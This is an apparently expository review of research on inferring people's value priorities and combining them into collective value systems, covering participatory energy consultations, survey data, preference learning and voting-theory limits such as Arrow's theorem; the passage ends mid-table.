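Researchers have traditionally used questionnaires to estimate people's value priorities. Schwartz's survey, for instance, asked people to rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 for a value they opposed to 7 for one of supreme importance. Critics say these questionnaires are incomplete and insensitive to context.

Researchers can try to infer people's values from their behaviour, but the same behaviour can have different motives. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) give the example of somebody who installs solar panels, who might do so for sustainability, to save money, for both reasons or for neither. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) adds that one person can hold values with opposing motivations at the same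 time.

Liscio and colleagues therefore also use the reasons people give for their choices. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deliberating. When a person's reasons and choices conflict, their methods give priority to the reasons. The methods that dealt with such conflicts gave better estimates when tested against the judgements of human evaluators. Liscio and colleagues also tried directing further questions first to the people whose reasons and choices disagreed most, but this did not clearly beat standard ways of selecting texts for people to label.

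The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgements come mostly from quick intuitions. If he is right, the reasons people write down may be afterthoughts. Liscio and colleagues reply that they want to support public participation and do not claim to model how individuals make moral decisions. That seems a fair answer for a council, which has to respond to the reasons its residents give, but it would be a weaker one for a program that has to predict what residents will do.

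### The Frisian consultation

Much of this work uses the 2020 consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Policymakers had developed the six options with a panel of 45 citizens. Each participant divided 100 points among the options and could then write a reason for each option they had given points to. On average, participants gave 29 points to the option of the municipality taking the lead, 22 to residents generating their own energy, and fewer than 5 to supplying the whole country. Only 876 participants gave at least one reason, and together they gave 3,229 reasons. The five values are those that participants mentioned most.

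Lera-Leri and colleagues describe how the points and reasons become a value system:

1. Everybody starts with the same matrix of ones and zeros, which records the values that seem relevant to each option.
2. The method compares a person's reasons with one another. Suppose that landscape and cooperation are both relevant to two options, and the person defends one option by landscape and the other by cooperation. In each case the value that the person left out becomes 0.
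3. It compares the reasons with the choices. If a person defends storage by cooperation, which the starting matrix treats as irrelevant to storage, that entry becomes 1, and the entry for a value the person did not mention becomes 0.
4. For each value, it adds up the points that the person gave to the options for which the value is relevant. These totals rank the values, and a value that the person mentioned wins a tie against one that the person did not.

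In the worked example, a participant gives 30 points to the municipality, 40 to residents, 10 to the market and 20 to concentrated generation. The totals are 100 for cost-effectiveness, 90 for landscape, 80 each for leadership and cooperation, and 70 for self-determination. The participant mentions cooperation but not leadership when giving reasons, which breaks the tie and puts cooperation third. The differences are small, and dividing each total by their sum of 420 would give weights between 0.17 and 0.24.

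The procedure favours some answers from the start. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options in the shared matrix, so it starts with the full 100 points however a person divides them among the options, and only the person's written reasons can lower that score. An entry of 0 is also ambiguous, because Bouke, who thinks wind parks ruin the landscape, gets the same 0 as somebody who thinks the landscape is irrelevant or who didn't mention it. And because people explained only the options they supported, the data contain few reasons against any option. In the finished matrices, even the most common link, between leadership and the municipality taking the lead, appears for only 45.2% of people.

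Not every study covers all 876 people: Lera-Leri and colleagues use 795 value systems.

### The European Values Study

The other common dataset comes from the 2017 wave of the European Values Study, a large survey of what Europeans believe. Lera-Leri and colleagues treat each of 34 countries as one individual. They use two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two "actions", divorce and parenthood by homosexual couples.

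All the numbers come from three survey questions. The share of citizens who call religion important in their lives becomes the country's degree of preference for religiosity over permissiveness, and the remaining share becomes its degree of preference for permissiveness over religiosity. The other two questions are whether divorce can be justified and whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. Religious citizens' answers show how far each action promotes or demotes religiosity, and non-religious citizens' answers show the same for permissiveness.

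| Country | Preference for religiosity | Religiosity: parenthood | Religiosity: divorce | Permissiveness: parenthood | Permissiveness: divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Estonia | 0.26 | −0.52 | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.24 |
| Georgia | 0.94 | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.32 |

The row for Georgia shows the problem with this construction. Taken literally, it means that divorce goes against permissiveness there, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary sense of "permissiveness". The figure records that non-religious Georgians tend to disapprove of divorce. It also seems doubtful that everyone who finds religion unimportant puts permissiveness first. Lera-Leri and colleagues present the case as a simplified illustration of their method, and it is best read that way, not as a finding about Europe.

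### Learning value systems from choices

Both datasets depend on people to choose the values and interpret the answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to automate more of this. Their 2025 study uses the choices of 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two connections nine times. The connections differed in travel time, price, number of changes, and the interval between trains. They assumed three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They defined a connection as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval, and when these two criteria conflicted, they left the comparison to the model.

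The model has to learn a scoring function *A* for each value, shared by all travellers, and a set of weights for each group of travellers. It turns scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of choosing connection *e* over *e′* is

exp *A*(*e*) / (exp *A*(*e*) + exp *A*(*e′*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. The train study repeatedly assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best fit that traveller's choices, then adjusts the weights and scoring functions. Agreement with the researchers' definitions of the values takes priority over fitting the choices.

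A single value system for all travellers matched 80.7% of their choices and put almost all its weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the model exploited the 28% of cases in which they had left comfort undefined. If so, what the model learned as "comfort" was partly whatever predicted people's choices. With three groups, the match rose to 84.5%. About 262 travellers cared mainly about comfort, 88 mainly about time and 38 mainly about cost. The number of groups was partly a judgement call. The researchers' own index favoured two, but two groups fitted hardly better than one.

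For comparison, they trained a model that ignored the three values and learned only to predict choices. It matched 96.4% of the choices, but its scores agreed with the definitions of the values about half the time or less, no better than chance. So describing these travellers by three values and a set of weights makes them easier to understand, but predicts their choices considerably less accurately.

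### When different values produce the same choices

The 2026 study by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues deals with sequences of actions and uses simulated people whose true weights the researchers know. The method first learns a reward function for each value from pairs of action sequences, labelled with how much better one of them serves that value. It then uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the weights until a simulated agent with those weights behaves in the same way as the observed person.

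One test simulated six firefighters in a burning high-rise who had to balance professionalism (sound and safe practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The method recovered the weights each firefighter gave these values to within 0.002.

The other test used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values: sustainability (less fuel), comfort (slower roads) and efficiency (less time). The learned weights led to exactly the same routes as the true ones, but some of the learned weights were wrong.

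| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Agreement on random pairs of routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |

This is because faster roads in this network also tend to save fuel. Somebody who cares only about time and somebody who cares partly about fuel will often choose the same roads, so one cannot tell them apart by their routes. In statistical terms, the weights are not *identifiable* from the choices, and more observations of the same kind would not change that.

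The error is harmless as long as the roads stay the same. But suppose the city opens a road that is just as comfortable, saves 0.4 on the scale for fuel and costs 0.1 on the scale for time. The driver in the second row of the table does not care about fuel, so the new road is worse for her by 0.067. Under the learned weights it is better by about 0.015, so a navigation program that relied on them would recommend the wrong road. Such errors matter to policymakers, who want to know people's values largely to predict how they will respond to something new. Data on choices that trade one value against another, such as whether to take a slow road that saves fuel, would help to correct them.

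Even the good results come from favourable conditions. The simulated people actually had linear weights and acted on them, and the researchers provided precise comparisons for each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it remains unclear how far the results apply to real data.

### Trade-offs, outcomes and context

All the weighted sums assume that values are *commensurable*, meaning that enough of one can make up for a loss of another. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that their approach eventually commits them to this, though not to any particular way of combining values. The assumption seems harmless for train tickets, but much less so for the neighbour's dialysis machine, since a weighted sum implies that some saving on electricity would justify cutting its power. A designer can avoid this by treating the neighbour's supply as a fixed limit and applying weights only within it. A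 designer can also use a partial order, which leaves some pairs of values unranked, but a program that has to act will then sometimes need a person to decide.

In the train study, the model that matched 96.4% of choices also gave each connection a single score, so it allowed trade-offs as freely as simple weights on three values do. Its success is evidence against those simple weights but not against trade-offs in general, so the study doesn't settle whether values are commensurable.

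Sierra and colleagues also assume *consequentialism*, the view that outcomes decide how good an action is, as do Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues in both of their studies. Many people, however, think that some actions are wrong whatever their results. Osman and d'Inverno accommodate this view by allowing a checkable property to concern the action itself, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable. Recording each lie as part of the state and giving it a one-point penalty would not be equivalent to this rule, because a program that adds up penalties would tell one lie to prevent five, which a person who accepts the rule would not do.

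Priorities also change with the situation. Lera-Leri and colleagues mention people who usually put freedom before safety but reverse the order in a pandemic. But Liscio and colleagues recommend values as a basis for long-term policy because people's priorities tend to be stable over time. Both could be right if priorities are stable within a context and differ between contexts, but then a value system estimated from six energy options is weak evidence of people's priorities on parking or schools.

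The data on Swiss travellers offer some evidence that context influences people's priorities. In the group that cared mainly about time, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. In the group that cared mainly about cost, 16% were going shopping, compared with 8% overall. But each traveller reported only one kind of trip, so the data cannot show whether the same person would have different priorities on a business trip and a shopping trip.

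Choices alone also cannot show whether people's values have changed or their beliefs about the options. In a weighted sum, doubling the weight of safety has the same effect on the comparison between options as doubling every option's score for safety. People who stay at home in a pandemic may care more about safety than before, or they may care as much as ever but think going out has become more dangerous. Better information could change the behaviour of the second group but might have little effect on the first. Telling the groups apart requires asking people how dangerous they think each option is, separately from how much safety matters to them.

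## Combining many value systems into one or several

A council that has a good estimate of every resident's value system still has to choose one energy policy. Using voting theory to combine residents' rankings of values is not enough, as Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) explain in *Finding our common moral values*, because people can rank a value equally highly and disagree about what it requires. Two people may both rank security first when one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. Any reasonable rule for combining their rankings will put security first without resolving their disagreement about guns.

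Anke and Bouke have the same problem, because they agree on the weights (0.6 for landscape and 0.4 for self-determination) but not on which option protects the landscape. If the council averages their value systems, the weights stay the same. In the averaged matrix, wind parks and home generation each score 0.5 for landscape, so landscape no longer favours either option. Home generation wins by 0.7 to 0.3, entirely because of self-determination, which both rank second.

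A collective value system can still be useful. Abia and colleagues give the example of participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. The 2023 round in Paris, one of the most successful, had 137,622 participants, or about 6.5% of the population. A value system that represents the whole city could correct for the absence of the residents who didn't take part. Abia and colleagues cite work by Serramia and others in which a budget based on both the votes and such a value system largely satisfied participants and non-participants.

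### Four design choices

According to Abia and colleagues, anyone who designs a method for combining value systems has four choices to make:

1. Does each person's own interpretation of a value count, or does everyone use a shared one?
2. Should the result minimise total disagreement, protect the people furthest from it, or do something in between?
3. Is the method for general use or for one particular application?
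4. Should a computer combine the value systems, or should people deliberate until they agree?

Abia and colleagues recommend using people's own interpretations of a value where these differ only slightly, and a shared one where people hold opposite views. A shared interpretation makes different people's weights easier to compare, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also mention, because the weights refer to the same thing. But if people hold opposite views, somebody has to decide whose view becomes the shared one, and the losing side may reject everything that follows. Abia and colleagues also suggest splitting the label, for example into "public security" and "private security", which seems better. Anke and Bouke's disagreement would then show up as different weights for "open countryside" and "no turbines nearby".

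A designer combining value systems for a single application can aim directly at good decisions. Abia and colleagues propose *minimal decision divergence*, which selects the collective value system whose ranking of the available actions is closest to the rankings that individuals' own value systems imply. This suits a choice among six energy options better than one among thousands of actions, where the designer would have to use a sample of the actions.

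Deliberation, as in a citizens' assembly, can produce compromises that people accept voluntarily, and may raise arguments that no survey covered. But it is slow, the same people might reach a different conclusion on another day, and groups are prone to conformity and polarisation.

### The distance method

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed a computational method, and Lera-Leri and colleagues extended it in 2024. It looks for the collective value system at the smallest distance from all the individual ones. It does this twice, once for people's interpretations and once for their priorities, using a formula from González-Pachón and Romero:

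Uₚ = ( Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · |Tᵢ[j] − T[j]|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Here Tᵢ[j] is entry *j* in person *i*'s list or matrix, and T[j] is the same entry in the collective one. Person *i*'s influence is wᵢ, which is 1 for everybody if all count equally. The designer chooses *p* ≥ 1, and a computer finds the T that minimizes Uₚ.

Suppose five residents give landscape weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. With p = 1, Uₚ is the total distance between the residents and the consensus. If the consensus moves from 0.36 to 0.35, four residents are closer by 0.01 and one is further away by 0.01, so the total falls by 0.03. Below 0.3, moving down brings the consensus closer to three residents and further from two, so the total keeps falling until the consensus reaches 0.2, the median (the middle value when the weights are in order).

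With p = 2, the formula squares the distances, so large ones count for more. The best consensus is the point where the total distance to the residents below it equals the total distance to those above it. Here that point is 0.36. The lower four residents are 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.06 away, a total of 0.54, and the fifth is also 0.54 away. This is the ordinary average, and Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that p = 2 always gives the average, weighted by influence.

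As *p* grows, the largest distance dominates. With *p* = 10, a distance of 0.54 counts nearly 200,000 times as much as one of 0.16. With *p* = ∞, only the largest distance matters, so the best consensus is halfway between the two extremes, at 0.55.

| *p* | Consensus | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.35 |

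Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the total disagreement in society, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls. Both labels depend on treating distance from the consensus as a loss of welfare. If dissatisfaction grew with the square of the distance, a utilitarian minimising the total would choose the average instead of the median.

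The egalitarian label is more doubtful, because p = ∞ favours whoever has the most unusual opinion, whether or not that person is disadvantaged. Abia and colleagues make a good case for protecting minorities. A proposal to replace stairs with ramps, for example, may never win a vote because it matters greatly to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. But if the resident at 0.9 is a rich landowner who wants an unspoilt view, the formula protects the landowner. It also ignores how many people hold each opinion, so the consensus would be 0.55 even if 1,000 residents were at 0.2.

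The combined weights also don't always add up to 1. Suppose three residents give three values weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The medians are 0.2 for each value and add up to 0.6, while the midpoints are 0.4 and add up to 1.2. Averages always add up to 1, but with any other *p* the designer may have to rescale the weights.

### Results for Súdwest-Fryslân and for Europe

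Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 795 value systems from the Frisian consultation. Each includes a ranking of the five values, estimated from the participant's points and written reasons. The consensus gives each value an average-like position, which can be fractional. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and landscape tied at position 2, and leadership, cooperation and self-determination tied at 3. With p = 2, cost-effectiveness (2.14) moved ahead of landscape (2.53), and the other three were all at about 2.9. With p = ∞, all five values were at exactly 3, which is the midpoint when one person ranks a value first and another ranks it last.

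The consensus about which values each option serves was more extreme:

- With p = 1, all 30 entries were 0, because no link between a value and an option had the support of more than half the participants.
- With p = 2, each entry was the share of participants who made that link, such as 39.6% for self-determination and home generation.
- With p = ∞, all 30 entries were 0.5, because for every link at least one person made it and at least one did not.

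So the two results with an ethical label were useless for choosing a policy, because when every entry is the same, every option gets the same score whatever the weights. The shares from p = 2 add up to about 2.8, so the average participant made nearly three links, none of which appear in the utilitarian consensus. With equal weights for the five values, the top three options under the p = 2 shares are the municipality taking the lead (0.158), home generation (0.156) and concentrated generation (0.104). Participants also gave these three options the most points.

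Lera-Leri and colleagues used the method to combine the 34 European countries' preferences for religiosity over permissiveness, where 0.5 means indifference. They ran it once with all countries weighted equally and once with countries weighted by population.

| *p* | Equal influence | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

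When countries are weighted by population, "Europe" prefers permissiveness if p is 1 or 2 and religiosity if p is 3 or more. At p = ∞, population has no effect. The figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between the Czech Republic (0.22) and Georgia (0.94), and the other 32 countries could have given any answers between those two without changing it. This supports McKinlay and colleagues' point that combining values is itself a value-laden step, in which different methods are likely to benefit different people.

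The figure of 0.504 is also less precise than its three decimals suggest. In Lera-Leri and colleagues' table, 17 countries are below one half and 17 above, and the two in the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. Every number between those two gives the same total distance. Lera-Leri and colleagues read 0.504 as a barely noticeable preference for religiosity, but 0.49 would have been an equally good answer and would have indicated the opposite preference.

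Similarly, at p = ∞, the 2022 paper reports a consensus of 0.234 for how far divorce promotes permissiveness, while the 2024 paper reports 0.159. Both values satisfy the formula, because it then depends only on the largest distance in the whole matrix. That distance is in a different entry, parenthood by homosexual couples, on which Azerbaijan (−0.85) and Iceland (0.70) are furthest apart. A designer who uses p = ∞ therefore needs an extra rule to settle the remaining entries, such as taking the midpoint of each.

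To help decision-makers choose *p*, Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend finding the value at which the consensus is equally far from the two extremes. This value was close to 3 for the Frisian data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. It can also differ between the interpretations and the priorities in a value system. When countries were weighted by population, *p* = 2.5 was on the egalitarian side for their interpretations and on the utilitarian side for their priorities.

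### Combining over values or over people first

To score an option for a whole group, a designer has to combine ratings across values and across people, and the order can change which option wins. Suppose three residents weight landscape and cooperation equally and rate a storage plant on both. The first rates it 1 for landscape and 0 for cooperation, the second 0 and 1, and the third 0 and 0. All three rate a rival plan at 0.3 on both values, so it scores 0.3 by any method.

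If the designer combines over values first, the residents' totals for the storage plant are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the designer then combines them. If the designer combines over people first, the residents' ratings are 1, 0 and 0 for landscape and 0, 1 and 0 for cooperation, and the designer combines each set before applying the weights.

| Rule for combining people | Values first | People first |
|---|---|---|
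| Median (p = 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average (p = 2) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Midpoint of the extremes (p = ∞) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With the median, the storage plant beats the rival if scores are combined across values first and loses if they are combined across people first. The midpoint reverses both results. The median gives 0 in the second column because only a minority sees merit in the plant under each value, although the two minorities together are a majority. The same effect left the utilitarian matrix for Súdwest-Fryslân empty.

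Plain averages avoid this problem only if everyone has the same weights, because both steps are then additions and their order does not matter. Suppose one resident gives landscape a weight of 0.9 and thinks the plant serves only that value, while another gives cooperation 0.9 and thinks the plant serves only cooperation. Each gives the plant a total of 0.9. If the designer averages the weights and the ratings separately, both weights and both ratings become 0.5, so the plant scores 0.5. A rival that both residents rate at 0.6 would win, although both prefer the plant. Because the distance method combines interpretations and priorities separately, it can make this mistake even with p = 2. A designer can detect the mistake by comparing the collective ranking of options with the individual ones, as minimal decision divergence requires.

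Published methods combine distances in different orders. Lera-Leri and colleagues' formula pools the distances for all entries and all people at once. Abia and colleagues' version first measures how far each person's whole value system is from the consensus, then combines these distances across people. Suppose one resident is 0.5 away from the consensus on a single entry, and another is 0.3 away on each of five entries. With p = ∞, Lera-Leri and colleagues' formula gives priority to the first resident, while Abia and colleagues' gives priority to the second if a person's distance is the sum over entries.

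In *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty*, López-García, Criado and Such (2026) combine people's assessments of each value before combining the values. In their example, a university compares multiple-choice and open-answer exams on fairness and cost. For each value, it merges the staff's assessments into a fuzzy number, which describes a range of scores instead of a single one. It then combines the values using a kind of average with its own parameter *p*, which runs from −∞, where only an option's worst value counts, to +∞, where only its best one does. The university sets a lower and an upper bound for each weight and sees how the scores vary between them, which avoids the false precision of fixed weights. But the merged assessments don't show whether the people who thought an exam unfair also found it expensive.

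### Letting people choose the principle

In the European data the choice of *p* decided which value came first, so whoever sets it has considerable power. Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, leave the choice to the people concerned. Each person says how strongly they prefer utilitarianism to egalitarianism or the reverse. Combining these answers also requires a *p*, which threatens an endless regress. Trevorrow and Ajmeri deal with this by trying many:

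1. Combine the answers with p = 1, then 1.1, 1.2 and so on, until a further increase changes the result by less than 0.005.
2. Average all the results, and choose the *p* whose result is closest to that average.
3. Use this *p* to combine people's interpretations and priorities.

They acknowledge that this reduces the bias without removing it, since the stopping point affects the average. A more serious problem seems to be that, on this description, *p* depends on how much people's answers differ, not on which principle they favour. If everyone gave the same strongly egalitarian answer, every *p* would return that answer, the search would stop at once, and *p* would stay close to 1, the utilitarian end.

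Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested the method on the 2016 European Social Survey, with countries as the individuals, tradition and hedonism as the values, and an EU-wide social benefit scheme as the action. For the principles, they used a question on whether a fair society needs small differences in living standards, counting agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian. In Austria, 1,394 people agreed and 188 disagreed. They admit that the question was not written for this purpose, and someone can easily want small differences in income and still think that the majority's values should decide.

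The method gave p = 2.5. Of the five consensuses compared, its consensus was the closest to the value systems of 10 countries. The one halfway between the utilitarian and egalitarian results (p = 2.2) was closest for 7 countries, the purely utilitarian one for 4, and the other two for 1 each. But the five consensuses were almost the same, with weights for tradition ranging only from 0.35 to 0.37 and support for the benefit scheme from −0.02 to 0. The halfway consensus had a lower median distance from the countries' value systems than the new method's did, at 0.062 against 0.114.

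The halfway point won seven of eight further tests, which used invented preferences about principles. The new method won only where people's principles strongly favoured their own values. This is unsurprising, because the votes measured only how close each result was to people's values. Somebody who chooses a principle because it is fair may accept a result further from their own values, so a test of this idea should ask people whether they accept the result. Trevorrow and Ajmeri also assume that people answer as if they did not know whether they were in the minority. Without that assumption, a minority could claim to be egalitarian to gain influence.

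### Several agreements

All these methods return one collective value system, however divided the population is. An alternative is to return one for each group. The definition in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* lets groups differ only in how they prioritize values, whereas Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also let them differ in what the values mean.

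In their method, each person has two tolerance bounds, one for interpretation matrices and one for weights. Two people can have a link only if the distance between their matrices and the distance between their weights are within the bounds of both. The computation then runs as follows:

1. Each person starts with their own value system and a link to everyone whose matrix and weights are both within tolerance.
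2. At each step, people move some way towards those they have links with, while a second force pulls them back towards their original position.
3. Links break between people who have moved too far apart, and new ones form between people who have come close enough.
4. The pull towards the original position weakens over time, until everyone in a connected group has the same value system.

The calculation is decentralised, so people share their current positions only with those they are linked to, and no central server has to hold everyone's data.

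How strongly each person pulls the group's rating depends on how much they care about the value. The four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing rate the car's safety at 7, 3, 3 and 1, and give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues calculate each person's loss by dividing the distance between their rating and the group's by 1 minus their weight, then squaring the result. If the group's rating were 4, the second friend would lose (1/0.4)² = 6.25 and the third only (1/0.7)² = 2.04, although both had said 3. If all four were in one group, the rating that minimizes their total loss would be about 3.1, compared with a plain average of 3.5. The people who care most about a value therefore have the most influence over what it means. That may be sensible for car safety, but with security and guns it would give the most committed people on each side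 the largest say.

The Frisian data did not include how far each of the 876 participants would compromise, so Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues gave everyone the same bounds, taken from the distances between pairs of participants. Setting the bounds at the lower quartile of those distances produced 45 groups, one of them large and many with a single member. The median produced 8 groups, the upper quartile 3, and the maximum 1. The researchers preferred the version with 8 groups, in which people's losses were almost as small as with 45.

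The European data, here covering 36 countries, gave 11, 2 or 1 groups. When there were two, one contained Italy, Portugal and most of Eastern Europe, and the other contained most of Western Europe. Both groups judged divorce more favourably than parenthood by homosexual couples. The paper says that the more religious group judged both more favourably, but the figures for individual countries show the opposite, so the paper probably swapped the groups' labels.

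### Does higher utility show a better method?

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report a substantial improvement in individual utility, which is the negative of the losses described above, over the distance method with p = 1 and p = ∞. Any method that forms groups would produce much of this improvement. For the five residents in the earlier example, with weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the squared distances from a single consensus at 0.36 add up to 0.372. If the resident at 0.9 forms a separate group and the others agree on 0.225, the sum falls to 0.0075, a 98% reduction. Putting each resident in a separate group would reduce the sum to zero, but no residents would have reached an agreement with each other.

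The comparison favours the new method in two other ways. It measures utility with a function that only the new method maximises. It also leaves out p = 2, which is the closest equivalent because a single group under the new method reaches a weighted average. The median and the midpoint were weak baselines because they had already produced matrices of only zeros or halves for these data.

The results show that a single consensus describes this population badly. To show that this way of forming groups is better than others, one would have to compare methods with the same number of groups, for instance by running an ordinary clustering method and averaging within each cluster. It would also help to form the groups from some of the participants and check how well those groups describe the rest, since groups that reflect real camps in the population should do better on this test than groups that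 fit the accidents of one sample.

### One rule from several agreements

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could propose different policies in different areas where particular groups are concentrated. This could work for home generation, where one village can go ahead without the next, but not for a levy on a shared cable, which the whole street has to pay, or for becoming the country's energy supplier.

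The designer could also combine the groups' agreements in a second round, as Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to do with communities of similar people. The result then depends heavily on how much weight each group gets. If the five residents form groups at 0.225 and 0.9, and the designer weights the groups by size, the average is 0.36, the same as without groups. If both groups count equally, the average is 0.56, and the resident at 0.9 has as much influence as the other four together. With 45 groups, many of them single people, weighting groups equally would reward anyone who refused to compromise.

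The groups may be more useful as a check on a proposed rule. Before adopting a levy, a council could work out how each group would judge it and look for a version that no group finds intolerable, though there will not always be one. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues derived a ranking of six energy options for each of the eight groups, and every option comes last or joint last in at least one group. Storage does best on this measure, coming joint last in only one group, while home generation comes last or joint last in four. Whether storage is therefore the right choice depends on how many people are in each group and how strongly they object, and the council would need a rule for weighing the groups' rankings against each other. Arrow's theorem applies to that rule just as it does to a rule for combining the rankings of individual voters.

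## What voting theory rules out: Arrow, Sen and judgment aggregation

A majority vote can fail to settle which value a shared system should put first. Suppose the battery programs on the street with the shared cable need a ranking of safety, privacy and efficiency for cases where these conflict. The residents fall into three groups of equal size.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
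| Tenants | Safety | Privacy | Efficiency |
| Homeowners | Privacy | Efficiency | Safety |
| Shopkeepers | Efficiency | Safety | Privacy |

Tenants and shopkeepers rank safety above privacy, tenants and homeowners rank privacy above efficiency, and homeowners and shopkeepers rank efficiency above safety. Every value therefore loses to another by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem, a *majority cycle*, in 1785. Each group's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined by majority vote.

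The council could hold two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining value. But the value that enters in the second round always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the winner. If safety faces privacy first, safety wins and then loses to efficiency, but if privacy faces efficiency first, privacy wins and then loses to safety.

A numerical objective cannot represent these majorities either, because safety would have to score higher than privacy, privacy higher than efficiency, and efficiency higher than safety. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) makes the same point about *reward models*, which AI developers train, using people's choices, to score each possible answer. It also proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a tester only has to look for those.

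### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting may be the wrong rule. Condorcet and his successors studied voting rules one at a time, but the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their standard form. A rule takes a *profile*, a list with one ranking of the options from each person, and returns a collective ranking.

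- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile. With three options there are 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties. It compares every pair of options and is transitive, so if safety is at least as high as privacy, and privacy at least as high as efficiency, then safety is at least as high as efficiency.
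- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences always reappear in the collective ranking, whatever the others prefer.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two. If nobody changes their mind about safety and privacy, a change of opinion about efficiency cannot reverse the collective order of safety and privacy.

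Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except social ordering.

### Why the conditions clash

One way to prove the theorem uses *decisive* groups. A group is decisive for one option over another if the collective ranking puts the first option higher whenever all the group's members do, regardless of how everyone else ranks the two. The proof shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

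1. Power over one pair spreads to all pairs. Suppose the collective ranking puts safety above privacy when the members of some group do and everybody else has the opposite preference. Now let the members rank safety first, privacy second and efficiency third. Let everybody else put privacy above both of the other values, and order safety and efficiency however they like. The collective ranking puts safety above privacy by assumption, and privacy above efficiency because everybody does. By transitivity it puts safety above efficiency. The outsiders could order safety and efficiency in any way, and by independence no other preferences matter to this pair, so the group is decisive for safety over efficiency. A similar profile, in which everybody ranks efficiency above safety, makes the group decisive for efficiency over privacy. Repeating these two moves covers every pair.
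2. Decisive groups shrink. The group of all residents is decisive, by weak Pareto. Take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts. Give one part the tenants' ranking, the other part the shopkeepers' ranking, and everybody outside the group the homeowners' ranking. Both parts put safety above privacy, so the collective ranking does too. If it also puts safety above efficiency, it sides with the tenants' part against everybody else, so by step 1 that part alone is decisive for every pair. If it does not, efficiency is at least as high as safety and therefore above privacy. Only the shopkeepers' part wanted that, so that part alone is decisive for every pair.
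3. Repeating step 2 leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

The profile in step 2 is the street's majority cycle. The proof assumes unrestricted domain so that the rule must give an answer for that profile.

### What a designer can give up

A designer who knows something about people's preferences in advance can relax unrestricted domain. If the question is whether the levy should be 0, 4 or 8 euros, each resident may have *single-peaked* preferences, with one ideal amount and less liking for other amounts the further they are from it in either direction. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that if the number of people is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, majority voting always yields a ranking, with the median person's ideal at the top. The street's preferences over the three values are not single-peaked in any arrangement, because each value is some group's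 last choice, and when preferences over three options are single-peaked, the middle option is nobody's last choice.

The rule may fail, however, if people's preferences are not single-peaked along a single line. The Frisian energy options differ in cost, landscape impact and who controls them, so no single line fits them well. Deliberation might help, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that it sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, but a designer cannot count on this.

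Most practical voting rules give up independence. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequences with an example of 23 voters and three options.

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
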